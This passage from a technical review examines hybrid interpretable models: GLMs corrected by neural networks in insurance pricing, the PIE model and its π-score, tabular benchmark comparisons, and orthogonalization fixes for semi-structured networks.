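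The network has an intercept too, and training it all the way to the minimum would also make the predicted and actual totals agree. But a network trained that far fits noise, so analysts stop training when the error on held-back data no longer falls. At that point the slopes of the training error are not zero, and the totals may differ. If a model predicts 3% too few claims overall, the insurer charges 3% too little, even if the model ranks drivers very well.

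Wüthrich repairs this with one more GLM. After training, the analyst keeps the original coefficients and the network's inner layers fixed and refits only the last layer by maximum likelihood, with the outputs of the last hidden layer as inputs. This fit does reach the maximum likelihood, so the totals match again on the training data.

The problem seems to be small for a CANN, because it starts from a GLM that is already balanced. Havrylenko and Heger considered the mismatch negligible for their purposes and did not correct it. Balance on old data does not guarantee balance on new policies. In the benchmark by Holvoet and colleagues, the GLM tariff predicted 5% less than the actual losses on held-out French policies, while the trees with a network came within 1%. On the Belgian policies, the GLM came within 1% and the trees with a network were 3% too low. Those totals include claim sizes,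 and the form of GLM used for sizes does not have the balance property.

### Using the network to find missing terms

Wüthrich and Merz also intended the CANN as a test of the GLM. If the network does not lower the deviance substantially, the insurer should keep the GLM. If it does, the GLM is missing something, and an actuary who identifies it can add it to the table and discard the network.

One way to look for missing interactions is to freeze the GLM and train a network on only two inputs, such as the vehicle's age and fuel. Wüthrich lists this as a variant of the CANN. A clear drop in deviance suggests that the GLM lacks an interaction between the two inputs, but the network may instead have corrected a badly fitted curve for either input alone. The method also requires a separate network for each pair of inputs.

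Havrylenko and Heger train a single CANN on all the inputs and read the interactions from its weights. Two inputs can interact only in a neuron that both influence, and the method assumes that this happens in the first hidden layer. For each neuron in that layer, it multiplies the smaller of the two inputs' absolute weights by a measure of how strongly the neuron affects the final output. It then adds these scores over all the neurons in the layer. A neuron with weights 2 and −0.5 and an influence of 3, for example, scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The method uses the smaller weight because a neuron with a near-zero weight on one input can't combine it with another.

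Because a high score does not show what form the interaction takes, the researchers fit a small GLM for each of the top pairs. This GLM keeps the old predictions fixed and adds one explicit term, such as the product of the two inputs. They recommend the term with the best fit after a penalty for extra parameters.

They first tried this on two million artificial policies generated from a known formula. The formula contained two interactions, between x4 and x5 and between x5 and x6, which they left out of the GLM. The network ranked these two pairs first and second. The pair x4 and x6 was a close third although it does not interact, probably because both inputs interact with x5. The GLM's deviance was 0.3314 and the CANN's was 0.3049. Adding the product of x4 and x5 reduced the GLM's deviance to 0.3134. A second round correctly identified x5 and x6, but adding their plain product did not help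 because the true term used the square of x5. With the square, the deviance fell to 0.3104.

The readable model therefore recovered about 79% of the network's improvement. Some of the rest may come from the effect of x3 alone, which was wavy in the true formula. The GLM had only linear and squared terms for x3, and a search for interacting pairs would miss an effect of a single variable.

The result on the French data is harder to interpret. The CANN reduced the deviance from 0.3749 to 0.3636, while adding any one of the ten candidate interactions to the GLM gave exactly 0.3696. Ten different terms are unlikely to be equally useful, so the drop may come mostly from something the ten fits have in common. The best interaction also depended on which of two standard penalties for extra parameters was used. It was the driver's claims record combined with region under one penalty, and the vehicle's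 age combined with its fuel under the other. The second pair has somewhat better support because it ranked second in the network and first in a separate analysis of boosted trees.

### Surrogate tariffs

A surrogate is a readable model built to reproduce what a black box has learned. Holvoet and colleagues built surrogate GLMs from their most accurate hybrid, which combines trees with a neural network. Their results therefore do not show how well a surrogate would reproduce a CANN based on a GLM.

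The researchers begin with partial dependence, which is the black box's average prediction when every policy is given the same value of one input and keeps its other values. Repeating this for each possible value produces a curve, and varying two inputs at once shows their joint effect. An algorithm then groups values with similar averages into bands. The researchers fit GLMs with different combinations of the banded inputs and pairs, and choose one by a criterion that penalizes extra terms. The result is an ordinary factor table built from bands and candidate interactions that came from the black box.

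The next table compares the two ways of recovering a readable tariff. In the first two rows, the black box is a CANN built on a GLM, and in the other three it is the trees with a network, scored on one of the six test parts. The last column shows the share of the black box's improvement over the original GLM that the readable tariff keeps.

| Readable tariff | Original GLM | Readable tariff's deviance | Black box | Improvement kept |
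|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, two interactions added | 0.3314 | 0.3104 | 0.3049 | 79% |
| France, one interaction added | 0.3749 | 0.3696 | 0.3636 | 47% |
| Australia, surrogate | 0.3817 | 0.3805 | 0.3782 | 34% |
| Belgium, surrogate | 0.5314 | 0.5308 | 0.5279 | 17% |
| France, surrogate | 0.2761 | 0.2738 | 0.2695 | 35% |

The surrogates were more accurate than the original GLMs, but they lost about two-thirds or more of the black box's gain in accuracy. The surrogate's advantage over the GLM was statistically significant only in France. For claim sizes, the Belgian and French surrogates had higher deviance than the original GLMs.

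The French surrogate is also much harder to read than the original GLM, which used six factors and no interactions. The surrogate uses eight factors and nine interactions. Five of the interactions involve region, so a reader has to look up several cells that depend on each other to find out how living in one region affects the price.

A surrogate's prediction can also be far from the black box's for an individual driver. For a 72-year-old in Corsica with a fast car and a very bad claims record, Holvoet and colleagues report that the black box predicts 0.519 claims a year and the surrogate 0.361, which is 30% less. For two less risky drivers, the predictions differ by about 5%. Because of such gaps, it is much safer to replace a black box with a surrogate than to use the surrogate to explain it. If the insurer charges the surrogate's price, the explanation is accurate because the surrogate's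 table is the actual tariff. If it charges the black box's price but shows customers that table, the prediction in the table is 30% lower than the one used to set this driver's price.

### A fully readable network, and larger portfolios

An insurer could also use a network that is readable from the start. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, propose the Actuarial Neural Additive Model (Actuarial NAM), which adds up the outputs of small networks, one for each input and one for each selected pair of inputs. Each output can be drawn as a curve or a heatmap, as with explainable boosting machines, and there is no corrector. The model can also guarantee that a worse claims record never lowers the predicted frequency, which a free-form corrector can't guarantee.

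On the Belgian data, the model used seven curves and five heatmaps. Its error (negative log-likelihood) was 0.3788, compared with 0.3803 for a GLM, 0.3798 for boosted trees and 0.3795 for an ordinary network. Differences in deviance are twice those in negative log-likelihood, so the gain over the GLM is about 0.0030 in deviance. In the benchmark by Holvoet and colleagues, the flexible CANN gained 0.0026 over its GLM on the same Belgian portfolio, and the trees with a network gained 0.0031.

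The comparison is rough because Laub and colleagues did not test a CANN, and the two studies used different GLMs and different test policies. Still, it suggests that an insurer could get most of the CANN's improvement without any unexplained part. Laub and colleagues suggest boosting their model with a flexible network as future work. That would again be an additive hybrid, but its base model would be stronger than a GLM, so the correction might be smaller.

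The size of the portfolio also affects how much a network can add. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, trained GLMs and networks on growing shares of a private motor data set, from about 200,000 rows to 4 million. Each row covers only part of a policy year, so the full set represents far fewer than 4 million years of driving.

| Training rows | GLM | Ordinary network | Best network in the main comparison |
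|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 million | 0.29343 | 0.29424 | 0.29282 |
| 1 million | 0.29236 | 0.29166 | 0.29147 |
| 2 million | 0.29212 | 0.29118 | 0.29104 |
| 4 million | 0.29200 | 0.29058 | 0.28984 |

The GLM had almost stopped improving by 2 million rows, while the networks kept getting better. With the smallest sample, the ordinary network was worse than the GLM. An even larger network, trained only on the full data, reached 0.28885, 1.1% below the GLM. Richman did not include CANNs or boosted trees in this comparison, so it does not show how a corrected GLM would scale. But if a GLM stops improving with more policies and a network does not, a corrector would probably have more to correct in a large portfolio, and the unexplained part of the price would then grow too.

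### Use by insurers

The evidence of industry involvement mostly concerns research and trials. The Swiss Association of Actuaries' data science working party publishes tutorials with code, and by 2019 one covered nesting actuarial models in neural networks. The collaborators Wüthrich thanks in the talk include employees of AXA Winterthur, Swiss Re and PartnerRe. This shows that people at insurers worked on the methods, but it is weak evidence of how their employers set prices.

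Havrylenko and Heger also ran their search for interactions on a confidential data set with about 11 million records and more than 50 inputs. A research centre funded by the insurer ERGO supported the project. Havrylenko and Heger report that the method was fast, but not whether any interaction it found entered a live tariff. They also write that CANNs "cannot yet replace" the GLMs that insurers use in production, and give lack of interpretability as one reason. Two years later, Laub and colleagues wrote that insurers were still slow to adopt deep learning as their primary pricing method, and gave the same reason.

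None of this shows whether any insurer charges premiums calculated by a CANN. Insurers have commercial reasons to keep their pricing private, and the one that supplied Richman's data allowed only anonymized summaries.

Regulation is another obstacle. Richman notes that many US states require insurers to file the models they use for rating, and that regulators may not accept large neural networks. An insurer can still use such a network internally to study its portfolio while setting rates with a simpler model. Adding the missing interactions to the GLM, or replacing it with a surrogate, fits this arrangement well because the insurer ends up filing an ordinary GLM.

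## Tabular prediction: an additive model corrected by boosted trees

An insurer usually has a tariff before anyone trains a corrector, so it makes sense to freeze the tariff. If there is no existing model to keep, an analyst can train both parts together and choose the split between them that gives the best accuracy. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) does this for tabular data, using a GAM with one curve per input as the base model and a set of boosted trees as the corrector. It also proposes the π-score, a single number that measures how much of the hybrid a person can read.

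### How PIE is fitted

A PIE prediction is the sum of one contribution from each input and one correction from the boosted trees. In an invented example, Wang and colleagues predict an income of $150,000 by adding $40,000 for a doctorate, $80,000 for a computer science major, $20,000 for working in California and $10,000 from the trees. The trees' amount is meant to cover interactions, which can't be divided among single inputs.

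Each curve is a weighted sum of simple fixed shapes, so fitting the GAM means choosing the weights. If α_j stands for the weights of input j's curve, g for the GAM and r for the trees, training minimizes

average loss of (g + r) + λ1 × Σ ‖α_j‖ + λ2 × Σ (1 + w²)

The loss is squared error for a numerical outcome and logistic loss for a yes/no one. The first penalty adds up the lengths ‖α_j‖ of the weight vectors, each the square root of the sum of its squared weights. It tends to set all the weights of an unhelpful curve to zero at once, which removes that input from the GAM. The second penalty runs over every leaf of every tree, where w is the amount the leaf adds to the prediction, so it discourages both large trees and large corrections. A very high λ2 removes the trees and leaves a plain GAM, while a very high λ1 removes the curves.

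The additive model and the boosted trees both start at zero. In each round, the algorithm holds the trees fixed and updates the curves one at a time, moving each curve's weights a step in the direction that reduces the loss and then shrinking them towards zero. It then adjusts the intercept, computes the residuals of the combined model, fits one new tree to them and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the model. It repeats this until the fit converges.

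The first tree is therefore fitted after the GAM has taken only one step, when the residuals can still contain much of what single inputs could explain. Nothing in the objective requires the curves, rather than the trees, to fit those patterns. The analyst chooses λ1 and λ2 by cross-validation, trying different values and keeping those with the lowest error on held-back data. That error depends only on the sum of the two parts, so cross-validation does not take into account how much each part contributes.

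### The π-score and the main results

The π-score divides the variance that the GAM part explains by the variance that the whole hybrid explains:

π = R²(g) / R²(g + r)

If the GAM part explains 60% of the variance and the hybrid explains 80%, the π-score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the GAM part predicts as well alone as with the trees.

Wang and colleagues compared PIE with XGBoost, a GAM fitted by itself and an explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM uses boosting to fit a curve for each input, then joint effects for a limited number of input pairs. The curves can be plotted as lines and the joint effects as heatmaps. The number of candidate pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs, reaching 7,140 for 120 inputs, and the EBM chooses among them using a rule of thumb.

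The table shows the percentage of variance that each model left unexplained on test data, averaged over five splits. The column "GAM part of PIE" gives the error of PIE's curves when the trees are switched off.

| Data | XGBoost | EBM | PIE | GAM alone | GAM part of PIE | π-score, PIE | π-score, EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 49.9 | 54.3 | 51.9 | 67.5 | 67.2 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
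| Protein structure | 36.1 | 49.5 | 35.9 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Ship engines | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Power grid | 4.6 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Household energy | 42.0 | 65.3 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 89.1 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Crime | 14.3 | 26.8 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 77.8 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Blog posts | 37.1 | 77.1 | 49.2 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

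PIE matched or beat XGBoost on five datasets and was clearly worse only on the blog data. It also did at least as well as the EBM on every dataset. On the crime and blog data, which have the most inputs, the EBM did worse than lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on its coefficients. Either EBMs perform poorly with more than a hundred inputs, or this one needed more tuning, which would make the comparison with PIE unfair.

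The EBM's π-scores are also hard to compare with PIE's. Wang and colleagues count only the single-input curves as interpretable, so they class an EBM's heatmaps with PIE's trees, even though people can read the heatmaps. On the power grid data both models score 0.82, but the remaining 0.18 comes from heatmaps in the EBM and from an ensemble of trees in PIE.

### Where the π-score fails

On the crime data, the GAM fitted alone left only 9.1% of the variance unexplained, against 7.7% for PIE. The GAM part inside PIE left 77.8% unexplained, because joint fitting had used the trees to fit variation that the GAM's curves could capture. The π-score of 0.24 is therefore not good evidence that crime rates depend mostly on complicated interactions.

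The trees' output on these data can't be mainly interactions. PIE and the separate GAM both predict the outcome closely, so their predictions must be fairly close to each other. The trees' output is PIE's prediction minus that of its own GAM part, so it is roughly the difference between two GAMs. Each GAM is a sum of curves, so their difference is also a sum of curves, which a person could have plotted.

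Dividing the separate GAM's R² by PIE's gives 0.98 instead of 0.24. The same calculation raises the score for the blog posts from 0.47 to 0.80 and for household energy from 0.20 to 0.30. On the other five datasets it changes the score by at most about 0.03, so the π-score is often reasonable. But readers can't tell from a low score alone whether the data or the fitting caused it.

The crime score is also unstable, with a standard deviation across the five splits of 0.24, as large as its average. With 120 inputs and only 2,215 rows, small differences in the training data may decide which part of the model learns a pattern first. Wang and colleagues also fitted a sparse version of PIE, whose GAM part uses at most eight inputs. They expected this to lower the π-score, because a GAM with fewer inputs can explain less. The score fell from 0.82 to 0.33 on the power grid data, with no change in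 error, but rose to 0.49 on the crime data.

The penalties also affect the π-score. In a test on the Parkinson's data, the π-score depended mostly on λ1, the penalty on the curves, and the prediction error mostly on λ2. An analyst could therefore raise the score by relaxing λ1, with little effect on accuracy. This would be sensible, but it means that the π-scores of two hybrids are comparable only if both were tuned with the split between the additive model and the trees in mind.

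Wang and colleagues suggest that users who want complete transparency could drop the trees and keep PIE's GAM part. This is poor advice for the crime data, where it would raise the unexplained variance from 9.1% to 77.8%. The GAM part was better than the separate GAM only on the wine and ship engine data, and by at most 0.3 percentage points, so fitting a new GAM is safer.

A high π-score can also mislead, because a split with a lower score can have more accurate coefficients. In the earlier four-outcome example, the regression explains 87% of the variance and its hybrid explains all of it, so the π-score is 0.87, but the regression's coefficient of 5 for x1 is wrong in every case. The alternative base model, 10 + 2·x1 + 3·x2, gives the same predictions once its own corrector is added. Alone, it is off by 6 in one of the four cases, so it explains 49% of the variance and the π-score is 0.49.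 But its coefficient of 2 for x1 is exactly right whenever x2 is 0, which is half the cases.

Moving a constant from one part of the model to the other also changes the score. Subtracting 3 from the original regression's intercept and adding 3 to every correction leaves all the coefficients and predictions unchanged but lowers the π-score from 0.87 to 0.36. Some of the 77.8% on the crime data could come from a harmless offset like this, but the reported figures don't show how much.

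### Fitting the curves first

*Automatic Componentwise Boosting* (Coors, Schalk and colleagues, 2021) avoids the crime problem by fitting the parts in order. It first boosts single-input curves, then adds joint effects of pairs, and finally fits deep trees to the remaining error. Each stage starts from the previous stage's predictions and ends when the error on held-out data fails to improve twice in a row. The second stage considers only the pairs that appear most often in 500 trees of depth two, to avoid trying every pair.

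The system reports how much each stage reduced the error. On census income data, the curves accounted for 53.6% of the total reduction, the pairs for 28.6% and the deep trees for 17.9%. A reader can plot everything in the first two stages, which together account for about 82% of the reduction. Coors and colleagues treat the deep trees' share as a measure of both how complex the data are and how much to distrust the readable part.

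This share is easier to interpret than the π-score of a jointly fitted hybrid, because the trees are fitted only after the curves. The trees can still pick up single-input patterns if the first stage stops too soon. Fitting the interpretable model first also doesn't make its coefficients accurate for individual cases, as shown by the four-outcome example, where the regression was also fitted first. The next section covers methods that adjust the split after joint fitting.

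### A survey of 57 people

Besides measuring the model with the π-score, Wang and colleagues asked people how easy such models are to understand. The 57 participants were students of computer science, statistics and business at an American university, with an average age of 26. Each participant saw three models and rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to understand and explain the prediction.

Everyone saw a seven-input linear model and a six-input PIE model whose correction made up 10% of the prediction. The third model, chosen at random for each person, was either a PIE model whose correction made up 40% of the prediction or a 14-input linear model.

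The ratings differed only slightly. Participants found the PIE model with the 10% correction almost as easy as the short linear model, and easier than the linear model with 14 inputs. They rated the one with the 40% correction lower, and some said it was vague and less trustworthy because too much of the prediction came from an unknown combination of inputs. The version of *PIE* published in the *INFORMS Journal on Computing* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the method is nearly as interpretable as linear models.

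That conclusion is too strong if it rests on ratings like these, because the survey measured how easy the models felt. Participants did not have to predict how changing an input would change the output, and a prediction based on a coefficient can be wrong.

The survey's 10% and 40% are also shares of a single prediction, while the π-score compares shares of variance across a dataset, so a model with a π-score of 0.9 may make large corrections for some people and almost none for others.

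Wang and colleagues infer that people accept a partly hidden prediction as long as they know where the hidden part comes from. If so, the label on the correction matters a lot. On the crime data, it would be mostly false to label the correction as interactions, and readers could not tell.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability?

A more basic objection to hybrids is that the corrector may be unnecessary. On the crime data, the plain GAM beat XGBoost and came within 1.4 percentage points of PIE, so an analyst who tried the GAM first might not have wanted a corrector.

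Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for this view in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Rudin argues that an explanation added after training only approximates what a black box computes, so it will sometimes be wrong. A much more accurate black box would be worth using despite this, but Rudin holds that the difference in accuracy is often negligible for tables with meaningful inputs. One reason is that many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Another is that people who can read a model notice faults in the data and fix them, which improves the next version.

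The usual argument for adding a corrector is that some datasets contain interactions that readable models miss. In Wang and colleagues' results, PIE left much less variance unexplained than the GAM did on two datasets: 36% versus 68% for the protein data, and 45% versus 83% for household energy.

But the EBM is a better readable model than a plain GAM, and its heatmaps closed part of the gap with PIE. The EBM achieved 92% of PIE's improvement over the GAM on the power grid data, 85% on wine, 68% on Parkinson's symptoms, 58% on proteins and 47% on household energy. These results support Rudin's argument on the first two datasets, where the trees add little to what a person could plot, and the reply to it on the last two. The percentages are probably underestimates, given the doubts about how well the EBM was tuned.

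Earlier studies also differ on whether readable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, but by a limited margin. It also covers a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

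Larger benchmarks better show how often the gap matters. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053, with up to 200 rounds of tuning for nearly every model. It ranks them by Elo, a rating based on pairwise wins that is also used in chess. With tuning and averaging over several versions of each model, EBM reached 1292, compared with 919 for linear models, 1446 for XGBoost and 1532 for LightGBM, another boosted-tree library. By the Elo formula, an EBM should beat a linear model about 90% of the time and lose to LightGBM about 80% of the time.

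The losses in accuracy are not necessarily large. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's, 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 30.6% lower than the linear model's. The EBM, whose parts people can plot, therefore achieves much of the accuracy they attribute to black boxes, but not all of it. It was the best method on only one of the 51 datasets.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tested more datasets but limited the training data for classification to 1,600 rows. The comparison includes TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model, which is a large pretrained network that reads the training rows as context and predicts new cases without any fitting. The last column shows the paper's own method, TICL³, described below. The first four rows give accuracy (higher is better),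 and the last gives prediction error relative to the spread of the outcome (lower is better).

| Collection | Linear model | EBM | CatBoost (boosted trees) | TabICLv2 | TICL³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18, 69 datasets | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| TabArena-Lite, 38 datasets | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| TALENT, 181 datasets | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% | 81.7% |
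| BeyondArena, 98 datasets | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| TALENT regression, 119 datasets | 0.702 | 0.601 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.515 |

In classification, the EBM's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of CatBoost's on two collections and 2 points lower on TALENT. In regression, its error was 12% higher. The near-ties may not carry over to larger datasets, because boosted trees have little opportunity to learn complicated interactions from 1,600 rows. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since it reflects only whether the most likely class is right, not how good the probabilities are.

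TabICLv2 is a stronger black box than boosted trees in this test. It was 1.4 to 5.1 points more accurate than the EBM in classification, and its regression error was 20% lower. The EBM had nearly matched boosted trees on small data, but compared with TabICLv2, choosing the interpretable model again means losing accuracy.

The choice of readable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared only interpretable methods, on 216 datasets. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, were consistently the best. In classification, the ranking varied across datasets, and measurable properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. Anyone deciding whether a classification problem needs a corrector should therefore try several readable models first.

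Two recent methods are meant to keep the accuracy of foundation models while showing more of the calculation. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the network's last layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes. A user can see which training cases had the most weight, but not which inputs gave them that weight. Miftachov and colleagues report performance on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. In tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, the better of two versions was 0.5 to 4.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2.

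TICL³ is closer to PIE, except that its corrector is also readable. It fits one linear model to the whole dataset. For each new case, it then fits a second linear model to the first model's residuals on up to 400 similar training cases. Adding the two models gives a single set of coefficients for that case. The residuals are measured against TabICLv2's predictions instead of the real outcomes, so the linear models learn to imitate the network. The method came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2 in classification and beat CatBoost on all five collections.

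The coefficients reproduce each case's score exactly, but they don't show how TabICLv2 determines which training cases count as similar. An input with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction by changing which cases the method selects.

The shared linear model was also unnecessary for accuracy. On ten datasets, it was 76.1% accurate alone and 89.9% accurate with the local correction, while a version with only the local model reached 90.2%. The shared model did improve the explanations, since every case had at least one non-zero coefficient with it, compared with only 68% of cases without it.

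## Semi-structured networks: keeping the coefficients meaningful

In PIE's crime model, joint fitting let the trees absorb patterns that the curves could have captured. The same can happen in semi-structured networks, which train a regression and a deep neural network together and add their outputs. Several methods either stop the network from distorting the regression's coefficients or repair them afterwards. But the methods define a coefficient differently, so two of them can give different coefficients for the same predictions.

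### Why the data cannot settle the split

Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, writes the model as

prediction = Xβ + Uγ

X is a table with one row per case and one column per input, and β holds the regression coefficients. U holds the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, and γ holds the weights that combine them, so Uγ is everything the network adds. The network may use images or text, but it often also receives the inputs in X so it can find interactions among them.

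This overlap makes the split between the two parts arbitrary. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, point out that a deep network can approximate almost any continuous function, so its output may contain a linear part m·x as well as a nonlinear part f(x). Then

β·x + [m·x + f(x)] = (β + m)·x + f(x)

Two versions of the model can give a feature different coefficients, β and β + m, yet make identical predictions because the network offsets the difference. More data would not help choose between them, because both versions fit any dataset equally well. The regression part is identifiable only if moving any of it into the network would make the fit worse.

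*deepregression* (Rügamer, Kolb et al., 2021), a guide to a software package for these models, gives an example of how the network can distort a coefficient. In 1,000 simulated cases, the outcome is 2x plus random noise, and x goes to both a linear term and a network. The linear term's slope is 0.907 without a constraint and 2.002 with one, while plain linear regression gives 2.010. If the unconstrained hybrid predicts well, its network must be supplying the missing slope of about 1.1. Reading the unconstrained coefficient as the effect of x would understate that effect by more than half.

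Real data can produce a more extreme result. *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, Liew and colleagues, 2024) predicted the turning forces on people's joints from motion sensors. The readable part of the model showed no effect for a gyroscope on the shin before correction, but clear patterns for several joints afterward.

### Removing the trend during training

The first remedy, by Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, removes the linear trend from the network's features while the model trains. At every step, the software regresses each column of U on X and keeps only the residuals, which projects U onto the space orthogonal to X. These residuals have no linear trend in X, so the network can't supply any of the slope, though it can still contribute curvature and interactions. Rügamer later named this method online orthogonalization.

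The method fails with small batches. Networks usually train on a few dozen cases at a time, and the software has to run its regressions within each batch. If a batch has fewer rows than X has columns, the regressions fit perfectly, just as a straight line fits any two points. All the residuals are then zero whatever the network computed, so the network contributes nothing to the prediction and can't learn.

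The same happens when a whole dataset has more inputs than observations. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein consider this a property of the method more than a limitation, because the coefficients are then identifiable only if the model leaves out the network. This argument is reasonable for small datasets but not for small batches. A million rows are enough to separate the effects of 50 inputs from those of a network, yet training in batches of 32 would still reduce the network's contribution to zero.

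A case's prediction can also change depending on which other cases are in its batch, and the network contributes nothing to the prediction for a case processed alone. Rügamer shows that the variance of the extra error this causes is inversely proportional to the batch size, and suggests switching the projection off at prediction time, since a trained network's features should no longer have a trend.

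In the simulation behind this advice, the network's inputs were independent of X, so its features would have had almost no trend anyway. The advice looks riskier when the inputs overlap with X. The projection removes any trend before the software computes the error, so training doesn't teach the network to remove it. Switching the projection off could put the trend back into the predictions.

### Moving the trend after training

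Rügamer's own remedy, post-hoc orthogonalization, trains the hybrid without constraints and fixes the coefficients at the end. It regresses the network's output on X once, over the whole training set, adds the resulting coefficients to β and subtracts the same trend from the network:

trend = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Uγ)

new β = β + trend

new network part = Uγ − X·trend

Suppose three cases have x = −1, 0 and 1, and training has produced β = 0.5 and a network output of 1.5x + x² − 2/3. Because there is one input and the outputs average zero, the trend is the sum of x times the network's output, divided by the sum of x². That is (1.17 + 0 + 1.83)/2 = 1.5, so the repaired slope is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

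| x | Old regression, 0.5x | Old network output | New regression, 2x | New network output, x² − 2/3 | Prediction, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.50 | −1.17 | −2.00 | 0.33 | −1.67 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 2.33 |

The repair can't reduce accuracy because it leaves every prediction unchanged. It also avoids the batch problem. The regression needs only XᵀX and Xᵀ(Uγ), which are sums over cases, so adding them up batch by batch gives the exact answer. For a new case, the software subtracts the stored trend, so the result doesn't depend on the other cases in the batch.

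Rügamer applied the method to US flight records from a collection of about 120 million. Most of the interpretable curves barely changed, but the effects of scheduled departure and arrival times grew, so the network had been modeling part of those effects.

The readable part of that model consisted of smooth curves instead of straight lines. Analysts usually penalize wiggliness in such curves. If the repair leaves out this penalty, it moves too much of the network's output into the curves and makes them wigglier than the analyst intended. Rügamer therefore also proposes a version that applies the penalty during the repair.

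Having more inputs than observations is still a problem, because a linear model can then reproduce the network's training output exactly and the repair moves all of that output into β. The predictions stay the same, but the coefficients contain everything the network learned, including its interactions.

Rügamer compared the two remedies on six small public datasets, using four network designs. The table gives each method's lowest average squared error among the four designs.

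| Method | Airfoil noise | Concrete strength | Diabetes | Building energy | Forest fires | Yacht drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 120 | 7.1 | 140 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Hybrid, trend removed during training | 110 | 7.2 | 120 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Hybrid, trend moved after training | 3.4 | 4.9 | 57 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Network alone | 3.3 | 5.0 | 58 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The hybrid trained with the projection was barely better than the GAM. On the airfoil data, Rügamer found that the hybrid's network part was almost zero. This may be because the batches were small and each curve takes up several columns of X.

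The freely trained hybrid was about as accurate as the network alone. Rügamer suggests that the readable part improved on the network for the airfoil data, but that advantage appeared only when the network had one hidden layer. With two, the errors were almost equal.

The diabetes result probably exaggerates the benefit of a network. *NIMO* (Xu, Negri and Roth, 2025), which proposes another hybrid, reports that networks had no clear advantage over a linear model on the same 442 patients. Rügamer fitted the GAM with the same neural-network software as the hybrids, so the GAM's error of 140 may be due more to poor training than to any limit of additive models.

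### What a repaired coefficient means

The repaired coefficients are exactly what an analyst would get by regressing the hybrid's own predictions on X:

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Xβ + Uγ) = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Uγ) = new β

In the three-case example, the predictions are −1.67, −0.67 and 2.33, and the best-fitting line through them has a slope of 2. A repaired coefficient is therefore an average trend in the predictions.

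If training minimizes squared error and continues until no change to β can reduce it, the repaired coefficients are the same as those from ordinary linear regression without a network, or from two-stage fitting. At that point the hybrid's residuals have no linear trend in X, so regressing its predictions on X gives the same coefficients as regressing the outcomes on X. This explains why the toy example gave such similar values, 2.002 and 2.010. The small gap probably comes from stopping training early. In a logistic model, the repair works on log-odds, and the coefficients need not match.

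So the network doesn't make the coefficients describe linear effects any better. Rügamer's simulations show that the repair prevents large errors. With true coefficients spread between −2.5 and 2.5, the uncorrected hybrid's typical error was mostly above 1.5, about the average size of the coefficients, while both remedies generally gave estimates close to the true values. But each readable input had a fixed true coefficient in those simulations, so they don't show what a coefficient means when an effect varies.

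In the three-case example, raising x from −1 to 0 increases the prediction by 1, and raising it from 0 to 1 increases it by 3. The slope of 2 is the average of these steps and matches neither. The slope also depends on which cases are in the data. If the three cases had x = 0, 1 and 2, the same prediction formula would give a fitted slope of 4.

The repair can replace a coefficient that is right for many people with one that is right for nobody. In the earlier four-outcome example, the alternative base model, 10 + 2·x1 + 3·x2, had a coefficient for x1 that was right in half the cases. Regressing its corrector on the two inputs gives an intercept of −1.5 and a slope of 3 for each. The repair adds these to the base model, which produces the original regression, 8.5 + 5·x1 + 6·x2, whose coefficient for x1 is right in none of the cases.

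After the repair, the two parts are uncorrelated across the training data, so their variances add up to the total and Rügamer can report the readable part's share of it. In the three-case example, the repair raises this share from 6% to 92%. The 92% figure is a much better summary of how linear the model is, and unlike PIE's π-score, it doesn't depend on how training happened to divide the trend between the two parts.

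### Giving the network different inputs

An older solution is to keep the readable inputs out of the flexible part. This is the partially linear model:

y = β·x + g(z) + error

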